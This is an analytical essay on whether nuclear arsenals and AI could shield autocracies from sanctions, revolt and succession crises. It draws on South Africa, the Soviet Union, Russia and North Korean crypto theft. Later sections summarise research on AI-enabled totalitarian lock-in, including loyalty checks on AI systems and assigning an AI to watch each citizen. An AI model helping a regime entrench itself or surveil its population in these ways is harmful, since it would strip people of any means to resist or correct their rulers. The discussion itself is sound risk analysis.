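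Chase was acting to protect its money, though campaigners at home had also made lending to South Africa embarrassing. The government reached agreements to repay its debts slowly, but for years it could borrow little more, so the country had to export more than it imported. Whenever faster growth drew in imports, foreign currency ran short and the central bank had to slow the economy. Growth fell from almost 6 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 2 per cent in the 1980s, less than the growth of the population. Botha's government declared a national state of emergency in June 1986, detained tens of thousands of people and suppressed most of the street protest. It could not suppress the black trade unions so easily. In August 1987 about 300,000 miners went on strike for three weeks. They lost, and the companies dismissed tens of thousands of them, but the unions survived.

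South Africa was also fighting in Angola, where it backed rebels against a government that had Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. It wanted to protect its control of Namibia, which lay between the two countries. In late 1987 its artillery helped wreck an Angolan offensive. Early the next year its own advance stalled near the town of Cuito Cuanavale, and Cuba, whose force grew to about 50,000, moved troops towards the Namibian border. Cuban and Angolan pilots flew Soviet fighters that were newer than any South Africa had been able to buy under the arms embargo, and by 1988 the South African air force could no longer control the sky.

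White conscripts did much of the fighting. In January 1985 about 7,600 men ignored their call-up, compared with about 1,600 in all of 1984, though the army said many were students entitled to a delay. When an air raid killed a dozen soldiers at a dam in southern Angola in June 1988, the government had to judge how many more white deaths its voters would accept. That December it agreed to give Namibia independence in return for a Cuban withdrawal from Angola.

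By then, officials had been talking secretly for about three years to Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned leader of the African National Congress (ANC). F. W. de Klerk replaced Botha in 1989. On 2 February 1990 he legalised the ANC, and he freed Mandela nine days later. White voters supported the negotiations by 69 to 31 per cent in a March 1992 referendum. About 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and the 1994 election, so the transition was peaceful only compared with the civil war that many had expected.

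De Klerk also ordered the bombs destroyed soon after taking office, and technicians had taken them apart by the time South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He told parliament about them only in March 1993. He explained that the threat from Soviet-backed forces had gone. Some observers suspect that he also did not want the ANC to inherit the bombs.

### How much sanctions mattered

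Sanctions usually fail, but people often cite South Africa as proof that they can work. In 1986 the United States Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto to ban new investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel, uranium and farm products. European and Commonwealth governments adopted milder measures, and apartheid ended by 1994.

The economist Philip Levy doubted that sanctions ended apartheid. In a 1999 paper, *Sanctions on South Africa: What Did They Do?*, he argued that black political opposition, the rising cost of running an inefficient economy, and the fall of the Soviet bloc explain the change better. Trade sanctions probably cost the country less than 1 per cent of its income a year, because exporters found other buyers. Levy thought the sanctions had a mainly psychological effect. The immediate political response is also consistent with his argument. Botha tightened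 repression in 1986, and in the white election of May 1987 a party to the right of his own became the official opposition.

Other scholars think such estimates measure too little. *How Sanctions Work* (1999), edited by Neta Crawford and Audie Klotz, covers arms, oil, finance, sport and diplomacy as well as trade. It found uneven results, and some measures helped the government for a while. The arms embargo, for example, gave Armscor its start. But it also kept the air force from getting new fighter aircraft, which mattered in Angola, and the premium South Africa paid for oil was substantial. The loss of credit did more damage than any trade ban. Mandela thought sanctions important enough to tour the world in 1990 asking governments to keep them.

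The disagreement is partly about whether the bankers' withdrawal counts as a sanction. If it does, outsiders imposed a large cost. But the bankers were reacting to the township revolt, and would probably have renewed their loans without it. The revolt and the financial pressure reinforced each other, so no estimate can neatly separate their effects.

Levy's point about timing is well supported. De Klerk made his speech less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened. For decades his party had told white voters that the ANC would turn South Africa into a Soviet client state. The ANC received Soviet arms and money and had many communists among its leaders. By early 1990 that fear was fading, and the ANC was losing its main military patron. The Soviet retreat made the South African one easier, so the two are not independent evidence, and the second may be closer to a consequence of the first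 than to a separate case.

### Why the weapons did not help

Outside pressure worked through similar steps in both countries. Foreign lenders, rivals or embargoes first made the existing policy more expensive. The government then had to choose who would bear the cost, and some of the people who ran the country began to want a different policy. In Moscow they included generals and the heads of arms factories. In South Africa, business leaders who feared for the economy flew to Zambia in September 1985 to meet the exiled ANC. The rulers could still have used repression, but they chose to negotiate or to relax their control. This gave their opponents the elections, newspapers and legal organisations they used to take power.

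Nuclear weapons could not have deterred any of the events in this sequence. Nobody would have believed a nuclear threat over a bank loan, and no threat could have made Soviet computers as good as American ones. The people who took power lived in Moscow, Vilnius and Soweto, where a nuclear strike would also have killed the regimes' own supporters and soldiers.

The weapons had still deterred invasion, and they may even have made reform easier. Brooks and Wohlforth write that the Soviet arsenal provided a margin of safety that helped many officials accept the retreat. Giving up the western borderlands in 1941 would have invited conquest, but Gorbachev could let eastern Europe go and remain confident that no army would march on Moscow. If they are right, nuclear security made it less dangerous to grant the concessions that helped end the regime.

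Members of both ruling groups could also hope to keep some wealth or position after giving up power. White South Africans kept their property, and the settlement protected civil servants' jobs and pensions for several years. De Klerk became a deputy president under Mandela. Many Soviet officials took posts in the new republics or acquired the factories they had managed. North Korea's elite had no comparable prospects in a unified Korea governed from Seoul.

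### What automation could have changed

Reliable automated forces would have removed some of both regimes' weaknesses. South Africa could have kept fighting in Angola without losing conscripts. In Moscow in August 1991, the coup plotters would not have had to rely on soldiers who were reluctant to attack fellow citizens. But someone would still have had to order the attack, and Yazov himself chose to withdraw. Gaidar adds that even a division willing to crush the crowd would not have provided any grain or foreign credit.

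Strikes would also have mattered less, because governments with automated mines could have ignored striking miners. Hundreds of thousands of Soviet coal miners walked out in 1989 and again in the spring of 1991, when many demanded Gorbachev's resignation. South African miners dug the country's largest export, gold.

Cheap machine labour would have made the largest difference to apartheid itself. Apartheid's planners wanted black people to live apart from whites, but white-owned mines, factories and homes could not run without black workers. These workers therefore kept moving to the cities despite the law, and in 1986 the government abolished the pass laws that had restricted them. Factories also needed more skilled workers than the white population could supply, so they trained black workers, who then joined unions. With cheap machine labour, the government could have pursued separation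 without hurting its own economy. The black majority would still have had no vote and could still have rebelled, but it would have lost its power to stop production. This part of the immunity claim looks disturbingly plausible, and Levy's case strengthens it, since he puts the inefficiency of the apartheid economy ahead of sanctions as a cause of apartheid's end.

Automation would have helped less with the debts. Better farm management might have reduced the Soviet need for foreign grain, and a more productive economy borrows on easier terms. But automation would not have let either country control the world price of oil or gold.

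It would also have left the rulers free to change their minds. Gorbachev wanted a better kind of socialism, and de Klerk concluded that white rule could not last. Either could have told obedient machines to stand down. A thriving automated economy might have given them less reason to reconsider, since poor growth helped persuade them both. But Gorbachev also got his ideas from a generation of liberal scholars and officials who, in English's account, had been questioning Soviet doctrine long before he took power. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), saw this as a general problem for closed regimes, which have to expose their future leaders to foreign ideas if they want to keep up with their rivals.

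## Sanctions on autocracies, 1990 to 2026

Nuclear weapons do little to deter sanctions, and governments have used sanctions far more since the Cold War ended. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, notes that the UN Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions twice between 1945 and 1990 and eight times in the next four years. The more often sanctions bring autocrats down, the more a regime would gain from an AI-run economy that needed no imports. If they rarely do, most autocrats are already fairly safe from them, and AI would add less protection than the immunity claim supposes.

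### How sanctions work and who pays for them

Sanctions can work by making a country poorer until its government decides that the disputed policy isn't worth the economic loss, or its people revolt. They can also split the elite, since businessmen and officials who lose foreign markets or property may press the ruler to give in or help someone replace him. Sanctions can also deny the armed forces fuel, parts and machines, which weakens a regime even if its policy never changes. Pape calls this last aim economic warfare and measures it by the fall in military production, and ordinary sanctions by the fall in national income.

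An autocrat can often shift the losses from sanctions onto his subjects. He controls the police, foreign currency and import licences, and scarcity makes the licences more valuable. Suppose a car costs $20,000 abroad and sanctions raise its price at home to $35,000. Anyone with permission to import one can make up to $15,000, and the ruler decides who gets permission. He can also reward supporters with the businesses of foreign companies that leave the country. In 2023 the Russian government took over the local business of the French food company Danone and put a nephew of the Chechen leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, in charge.

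Pape argues that when sanctions stop trade, unskilled workers usually lose more income than skilled ones because there are so many of them, and that they also tend to have less political power. In white-ruled Rhodesia, sanctions lowered black incomes while white living standards rose. Pape adds that foreign pressure often lets even an unpopular ruler pose as the nation's defender.

### The dispute over success rates

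The most widely quoted success rate for sanctions, 34 per cent, comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott first published in 1985. The third edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) draws on 174 case studies. It gives each case one score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and another for how much sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. A fairly good result (3) with a modest contribution from sanctions (3) therefore counts, while a complete victory (4) with only a minor contribution (2) does not.

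Pape re-examined the 115 cases in the second edition, which covered 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes. He accepted a success only if the target gave up something significant, the sanctions or threat of them came first, and nothing else explained the concession better. Five of the 40 met these conditions. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to force, found no real concession in 8, reclassified 6 as trade disputes and left 3 undecided. This put the success rate at about 4 per cent, or 5 out of 115. After he removed double entries and other cases that he thought did not belong, it was 6 per cent, or 5 out of 85.

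Three of Pape's five successes were over small matters, such as the location of Canada's embassy in Israel. Only one of the five coincided with a change of regime. In 1990 Nepal's king gave up his monopoly of power, thirteen months after India partly closed the border because Nepal had bought Chinese anti-aircraft guns. Pape thinks even that crisis was mainly domestic.

Elliott defended the original count in *International Security*, and Pape answered her in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). They disagreed largely about how to treat cases in which governments used sanctions and force together. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, so he was right to set those cases aside. But an embargo and a guerrilla army can together bring down a ruler, and for most autocrats such combinations are part of the danger.

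Outsiders could not safely add an invasion to their sanctions against a nuclear-armed autocrat. Foreign armies or navies, or threats to use them, decided about half of Pape's 18 cases of force. The rest were five foreign-backed coups, three guerrilla wars and Nigeria's defeat of the breakaway state of Biafra. A nuclear arsenal would do much less to prevent these. The success rate against nuclear-armed regimes is therefore probably closer to Pape's figure than to the original one, though covert action would keep it somewhat higher than his.

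The Global Sanctions Database, a newer source, gives higher success rates. It contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4*). EXEL Magazine reports that its creators put the success rate at 30 to 50 per cent. These figures are probably generous, because the creators judge success largely from official statements and press reports, and governments often claim that their sanctions worked. The database's first paper, *The global sanctions data base* (Felbermayr, Yalcin and colleagues, 2020), found that the rate rose until 1995 and then fell. Some of that fall may simply reflect recent disputes that are unfinished.

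Like the record of nuclear threats, a count of imposed sanctions leaves out governments that gave in early. Suppose a powerful country threatens 100 others with sanctions, 40 give in at once, and sanctions later persuade 15 of the remaining 60. The success rate of imposed sanctions is 25 per cent, but economic pressure worked in 55 per cent of all cases. Pape's count could therefore understate the power of sanctions even if he judged every case correctly. The uncounted successes probably involved smaller demands, though, because few rulers would surrender power over a threat to their trade.

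Sanctions succeed less often against autocracies (27 per cent of cases) than against mixed regimes (34 per cent) or democracies (47 per cent), according to figures in Cato Unbound, an online magazine. By the same figures, sanctions worked in 46 per cent of cases between countries with cordial relations and 18 per cent between antagonists. The autocracies that worry people most are usually antagonists of the countries that might sanction them.

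### Whether sanctions shorten a ruler's time in power

A ruler may refuse every demand and still lose office because of sanctions. In *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, Marinov (2005) compared leaders under economic pressure with others across many countries and years. He estimated that the pressure raised a leader's risk of losing office in the following year by about 28 per cent. That is a relative increase, so a 10 per cent risk would rise to nearly 13 per cent.

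But governments may choose to sanction leaders who are already in trouble. Licht (2015) accounted for this, used better data on how leaders lost office, and found a much smaller effect. She concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright thought the effect of sanctions depended on the kind of autocracy. In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), a study of authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997, they found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to fall, including by coup. These dictators rule through individual followers rather than a party or an officer corps, and they buy loyalty with aid and oil money, which sanctions can cut off. Single-party and military regimes could raise more tax and spend more on police and supporters, and sanctions had little effect on how long their leaders stayed in power.

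If they are right, an economy run by AI would help a personalist dictator most, as long as its profits reached him and his followers. But all three studies concern leaders, and a party or junta can replace an unpopular leader and stay in power, so the risk to regimes is presumably even smaller than the risk to leaders.

### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Iraq suffered the harshest sanctions of the period. Four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with it. The embargo did not force Iraq to withdraw, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early in 1991. The council then kept the sanctions in place until Iraq could show that it had disarmed. Pape estimates that they cost Iraq 48 per cent of its national product for more than five years.

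Saddam Hussein's government responded to sanctions with a national food ration. The ration probably prevented a famine, but it also made nearly every family depend on a state ration card for food. From late 1996 the United Nations let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under this programme, and a later UN inquiry found that the regime had taken about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from the companies involved. The regime earned roughly $11 billion more by smuggling oil.

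How much the sanctions harmed Iraqis is disputed. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government seemed to show that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the government had manipulated the earlier data. Most Iraqis did, however, become much poorer.

The sanctions did better at denying Iraq weapons. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stocks of usable chemical weapons and concluded that Saddam had hoped to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Inspections and air strikes also contributed. Iraq's army was far weaker in 2003 than in 1990, which made the invasion easier.

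### Russia's economy since 2022

Russia is a more important case for the immunity claim. It has thousands of nuclear weapons, grows more grain than it eats and exports oil. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from international payments and banned the sale of many technologies. The European Union stopped buying most Russian oil, and the G7 countries tried to cap the price others paid.

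Many economists expected Russian output to fall by around 10 per cent in 2022. It fell by less than 2 per cent, then grew by more than 4 per cent in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025, when interest rates were very high and factories were short of workers.

Russian growth has stayed slow in 2026. Output fell by 0.2 per cent year on year in the first quarter, then rose by 1.3 per cent in the second and 1.0 per cent in the third, according to Interfax's *Росстат отметил рост ВВП РФ в III квартале на 1,0%* (2026). The third quarter gives the clearest picture, because the first had three fewer working days than a year earlier and the second had three more. These are preliminary official figures, and they include military as well as civilian production.

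Vedomosti's *Потребительский спрос стал драйвером экономического роста в III квартале* (2026) reports that in the third quarter retail sales rose by 4.2 per cent and manufacturing by 2.5 per cent, while mining, which includes oil and gas, fell by 2.7 per cent and farming by 3.9 per cent. Elvira Nabiullina, the head of Russia's central bank, told parliament on 12 November that the economy would grow by up to 1 per cent in 2026 despite drone damage to industrial plants. For 2027, the economy ministry forecasts growth of 1.4 per cent, and analysts surveyed by Interfax expect 1.2 per cent.

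The government's finances have suffered more than output. Oil and gas brought the federal budget about 8.5 trillion roubles in 2025, 24 per cent less than in 2024. World prices had fallen, the rouble had strengthened, and buyers demanded larger discounts after the United States imposed sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October. The budget deficit reached 5.6 trillion roubles, or 2.6 per cent of GDP, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the original plan. In January 2026 the government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 per cent, and oil and gas revenue that month was about half what it had been a year earlier. Since then, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz should have made Russian oil more valuable, but Russia has less of it to sell because its mining industry is shrinking.

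A deficit of 2.6 per cent of GDP is harder for Russia to finance than for most governments, because it can borrow little abroad and had spent roughly half of its liquid reserve fund by the start of 2026. Sanctions have made the war more expensive, but nearly five years of them have neither ended it nor removed Vladimir Putin. Geddes and colleagues classify his rule as personalist, which should put him in the more vulnerable group. Oil sales to China and India have probably protected him by keeping foreign money coming in.

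### Goods made at home and goods from elsewhere

Russian officials often describe any replacement for a Western product as import substitution. Only the replacements made in Russian factories make the country more self-sufficient. Others are Chinese, or are the same Western goods bought through a third country.

| | Made in Russia | From a new foreign supplier | Western goods by a longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
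| Cars | Lada models | Chinese cars and assembly kits | Western brands through neighbouring countries |
| Airliners | Two models still in testing at the end of 2025 | Few | Spare parts for Boeing and Airbus aircraft |
| Electronics | Older types of chip, some assembly | Chinese chips and computers | Western chips through Hong Kong, Turkey and others |

Russian car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022, to around 450,000, when Western and Japanese companies left. For a time AvtoVAZ, the maker of Lada, sold cars without airbags or anti-lock brakes because it could not get the parts. By 2024 Chinese brands had more than half of the new-car market. The government revived the Soviet name Moskvich at Renault's old Moscow factory, but the car was a Chinese design assembled largely from Chinese kits. Despite trade protection, Lada's sales fell by about a quarter in 2025, and AvtoVAZ put its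 workers on a four-day week.

Aircraft have been harder to replace. Russia already had two modern airliners, the MC-21 and the Superjet, but both relied on Western engines and systems. Engineers replaced about 40 imported systems on the Superjet alone. The government had hoped for deliveries of all-Russian versions within about two years, but neither had reached an airline by the end of 2025. Airlines kept flying several hundred Western planes, using parts from intermediaries or other aircraft.

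Russia is furthest behind in electronics. It designed some of its own processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made them until 2022. The best Russian factory could make chips that leading firms had introduced about twenty years earlier. In 2025 a Russian company completed a machine for printing circuits at 350 nanometres, a standard of the mid-1990s. Ukrainians have nevertheless kept finding recent Western chips in Russian missiles and drones.

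Third countries explain much of this resilience. Yalcin and colleagues find that sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them, but that the average effect was relatively small. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey became cheaper, and they suggest that this may offset the effects of Western sanctions and even bring Russia a net benefit. A net benefit seems doubtful for technology. Their trade data end in 2023, and trade values do not measure whether a replacement is as good as the original.

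Russia appears to pay heavily for restricted goods. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised the price of export-controlled goods by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere. Money that bought 100 parts in 2021 would therefore buy about 53 in 2024. Sanctions of this kind raise prices more than they cut off supply, and a government can keep buying as long as it has export income and a willing seller. Russia has swapped much of its dependence on Europe for dependence on China, which could raise prices again.

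### North Korea's cyber theft

North Korea can get money without selling anything, by stealing cryptocurrency. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, North Korean hackers have taken $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Most of the 2026 total came from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, which lost about $6.36 billion in October, mostly within 20 minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. According to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026), North Korea denies the accusation, which Kim Jong Un's sister called absurd.

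The Binance theft equals 22 per cent of North Korea's 2025 GDP, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). That implies a GDP of about $29 billion. But the thieves cannot spend all of it. TRM Labs says that companies and other bodies froze nearly $2.7 billion and that the attacker still holds $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* puts the net loss at $3.6 billion, or about an eighth of GDP. Even that exceeds North Korea's entire recorded trade with China in 2024, which was about $2.2 billion.

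The Straits Times also reports that North Korea's crypto income now far exceeds what it earns from its military relationship with Russia. This may be true of 2026 but not of earlier years. The Korea Times cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion in foreign income since 2022 from supporting Russia's war, well above the total for all the thefts since 2017. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that the hackers took only about $2 billion in 2025, and a single enormous theft doesn't provide a dependable income.

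The thieves also need help to turn cryptocurrency into money that foreign suppliers accept. Monitors from eleven countries reported in 2025 that North Korea relied heavily on Chinese traders and had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder its earnings, according to Prothom Alo's *বাইন্যান্সের ক্রিপ্টো চুরি*. Cyber theft makes the regime harder to bankrupt, but it depends on other countries having open financial systems, weak security and goods for sale.

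AI seems to be making the theft easier. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor's new techniques suggest it is making ample use of AI, though this is his inference. The attackers still relied on people. Binance traced the break-in to an engineer's laptop, and Carlsen says the group usually tempts employees with things like lucrative job offers.

### What AI could add to import substitution

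There is much less evidence that AI helps a sanctioned country make what it used to import. No well-documented case yet exists of a regime replacing a major import this way, so what follows is a forecast based on where Russia's attempts to replace imports have been slow.

AI is most likely to help Russia replace foreign software. When Western companies stopped supporting their accounting, design and factory-control programs there, users needed replacements, which Russian programmers could write and copy almost for free. AI that writes and tests code should shorten this work, which would especially help Russia because unemployment is very low and many of its programmers have emigrated since 2022. But running such AI on a large scale requires advanced chips, which foreign governments also restrict.

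AI could also help with design by searching old drawings, simulating a new brake or pump, and checking how replacing one part affects the rest of an aircraft. In factories, it could search sensor records for the causes of defects. But engineers learn much of what they know about a manufacturing process by running it. They would still have to wait weeks for each new batch of chips, however quickly AI analyzed the last one.

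Suppose a new airliner takes ten years: three for design, four for testing and certification, and three to equip the factory and train suppliers. AI that made design three times as fast would save only two of those ten years. It might also shorten the other stages by planning better tests or spotting suppliers' mistakes early, but the manufacturer would still have to test metal parts for fatigue and run engines for thousands of hours.

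Machines and materials are harder to supply quickly. A country that lacks precise machine tools needs other precise tools to make them, along with good bearings, lenses and very pure chemicals. An AI may be able to explain how to make all of these, but the country would still need the factories. Robots could eventually build them, but the country would have to build or import the first robots.

AI also cannot quickly find customers for Russian cars and aircraft. Russians bought about 1.3 million new cars in 2025, too few to support many competing models at low cost. Airbus delivers 700 or more aircraft each year, and Russia's airlines need only a small fraction of that number. Foreign buyers would want spare parts and safety approvals, and might fear being sanctioned themselves.

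This delay matters because sanctions that work tend to work fairly soon. The successful and undecided cases in Pape's recount lasted 14 months on average, while Cato Unbound gives an average of 4.4 years for successes and 8.5 for failures. Failures last longer partly because governments keep failed sanctions going, but few factories for a complex product could start up within Pape's 14 months, with or without AI. A regime that expects sanctions would gain more from AI if it began replacing imports years in advance. Once sanctions start, its survival depends at first on stockpiles, foreign currency and countries that are still willing to trade.

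## How AI entered the argument, 2005 to 2024

In October 2005 the economist Bryan Caplan described on Econlib a draft chapter in which he asked whether the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were short-lived by accident or because such regimes cannot last. AI appears in the finished chapter only in a footnote. By the 2020s AI was central to the discussion, but most writers were considering a regime that dominated the world. Their arguments are much weaker when applied to a single country with armed rivals.

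### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008) appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), a collection that also dealt with asteroids, nanotechnology and nuclear war. The chapter is about totalitarian regimes, which demand complete obedience from everyone, and not about dictatorships in general. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Nikita Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in all but name. Caplan denied that economic failure had forced these changes, since communist rule had been very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. He thought the new leaders were simply unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

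Caplan thought the main reason was that freer and richer countries existed for comparison. News of them leaked in, and high officials were especially likely to see them in person and lose faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, and Caplan expected that to help it last longer, perhaps by a few generations. But totalitarian societies learn slowly on their own, so the closed country might eventually fall so far behind its neighbours that foreigners could remove its rulers at little risk to themselves. Rulers therefore have to choose between exposing their successors to the outside world and falling behind it, which Caplan called the totalitarian dilemma.

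Caplan noted that merely authoritarian governments face only a weak form of the dilemma, because many give their people a tolerable life and can safely allow foreign contact. His evidence comes mostly from two countries. North Korea has handed power from father to son twice, and Kim Jong Un has kept the system he inherited even though he reportedly went to school in Switzerland. An heir who would lose everything if the regime fell may not want his country to become like a better one he has seen.

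*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that also suggests succession matters less than Caplan thought. Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But most dictators lose power before old age can kill them, so succession could still matter a great deal for the few who, like Stalin and Mao, are secure until they die.

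Under the immunity claim, a regime can escape both halves of the dilemma. A nuclear arsenal makes it dangerous to remove even a very backward regime, so falling behind need not lead to conquest. AI systems that do research could also supply new ideas without officials having to study abroad. But the regime would still need AI nearly as good as its rivals', and a model trained on foreign books and websites might bring in much of what the censors were trying to keep out.

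### World government and the 5 per cent estimate

Caplan instead argued that a totalitarian government could stagnate safely if it ruled the whole world, because its officials would have no better country to envy and no rival to keep up with. Stagnation might even help, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that endangers the regime". A world of a few totalitarian states, like Orwell's, would be nearly as stable, because each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies. The main danger to such a world would be secession, since any new country might liberalise and make the others look worse by comparison.

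He therefore feared world government more than any invention. Most of the technologies that worried him were biological. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify secret sceptics inside the ruling party, drugs might make people docile, and longer lives for leaders might postpone succession problems indefinitely.

Caplan discussed AI in a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, who had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the first country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. If he was right, a backward regime could hope to copy foreign AI, but its rivals could also copy any defensive system it invented.

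Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that these numbers involved a lot of guesswork. If nearly all of the risk comes from a single world state, he must have thought such a state about 20 per cent likely, since 20 per cent of 25 per cent is 5 per cent.

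The 5 per cent estimate has almost no bearing on whether one country could hold out against others. It would not include a totalitarian regime that kept its own territory for a thousand years in a world of two hundred countries.

### Institutions built from AI

*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that largely relies on machines instead of Caplan's unreliable successors. The institution would record its goals digitally, perhaps by storing whole AI minds that could judge new situations. Other AI systems would carry out the work, and the institution would protect itself from anyone who tried to interfere.

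Storing the goals is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a rule, each with a 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, and follows the majority when they differ. The chance of damage to a majority of the copies in the same year is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. The institution could repair any damage each year and store the copies on different continents, so that no single earthquake or fire could reach them all. But these figures hold only if the copies fail independently, and an enemy who attacked every site at once would make them fail together.

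Keeping AI systems loyal is harder, because a system that learns about the world may come to interpret its goals differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest often resetting systems to a state that the institution has already tested, and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and see whether they agree. The three writers are less sure of this part of the argument than of the rest, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, provided people first work out how to give AI systems the goals they intend.

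Even if all this worked, it would protect the institution only from internal decay. The paper claims that the institution could pursue its goals "until an external source stops them". Its estimate of millions of years depends on its starting assumption of uncontested dominance or agreement among most major powers. One of its examples of foreign intervention is the Aztec empire, which Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed after about a century, but the paper notes that this danger would not arise in a highly unified world.

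The safeguards also depend on having no rivals. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to check its AI, because it could ban faster but less reliable systems. If new inventions might confuse its machines about their goals, it could stop inventing. A country that did either while it had rivals would risk falling behind them, as in Caplan's dilemma.

AI surveillance could help a regime far more against its own people than against a rival state. *AGI and Lock-in* considers assigning one loyal AI to watch each person, and notes that in 2022 eight chips with perhaps as much combined computing power as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year. If computing became ten times cheaper every decade, which is within the range of past trends, the cost per person would fall below $1,000 a year in twenty years. A rich regime might then be able to watch its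 whole population. But it could not assign an AI to watch every weapons designer in a rival nuclear state, and those are the people most likely to find a way through its defences.

### Assadi's defensive advantage

Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers how a community might survive without dominating anyone. His paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is about what he calls an evolutionary future, which competition brings about and almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should.

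Assadi thinks a world government could prevent such an outcome by banning practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. States could also agree not to adopt them. If neither happened, defence might still become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and control its own future.

He gives several reasons why this might happen. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time nobody had ships that could reach them. This protected them as well as a strong defence would have. In the distant future, the physics of space may favour defenders, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A community could also compete hard until it reached a position that nobody could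 attack, and only then start living as it wished.

Assadi explains the reasons for doubt more briefly, but they are more relevant to a country on Earth. It is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence over attack. Even if it does, people may have to give up consumption now for security that only their distant descendants will enjoy, and they may refuse.

The Andaman Islands also show how such protection can end. Once ships could reach the islands, the British established a permanent penal settlement there in 1858, and disease and violence destroyed most of the groups the British met. The people of North Sentinel Island still live apart, largely because India forbids outsiders to visit them. India is far stronger than they are, and its restraint is a much less certain protection than the ability to repel it would be.

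Assadi also turns his argument into a formula. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi proposes no figures of his own. Invented values of 70, 60 and 50 per cent give a minimum of 21 per cent. Someone who thought a strong defensive advantage only 10 per cent likely would replace the 50 per cent with 90 and get 38 per cent. He aims to show that anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident that at least one of these safeguards will exist.

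A country with a strong defensive advantage in Assadi's sense would come close to full immunity, including freedom from any need to reform. Nuclear weapons provide immunity only from invasion. Assadi also requires the advantage to be stable, which a second-strike capability may not be.

### Clare's estimate for 80,000 Hours

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which Stephen Clare wrote in 2024 for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, brings these concerns together. Clare identifies three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: competition from abroad, resistance at home and the problem of succession. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. He argues that AI could weaken all three forces by giving a regime a military lead over its rivals, helping the police find dissidents, and continuing to pursue a dictator's goals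 after his death.

Clare then makes a rough estimate for about the next century:

- a 25 per cent chance that technology makes it possible for a ruler to entrench himself indefinitely
- a 25 per cent chance that someone tries
- a 5 per cent chance that whoever tries gains a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds.

Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. The last figure is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist.

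An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours page described the risk as much lower than Caplan's 5 per cent, but the two estimates cover different periods. Caplan's covers a thousand years, which at a constant risk is about 0.5 per cent a century, close to Clare's figure. This agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, because both are guesses and Caplan and Clare were estimating slightly different events.

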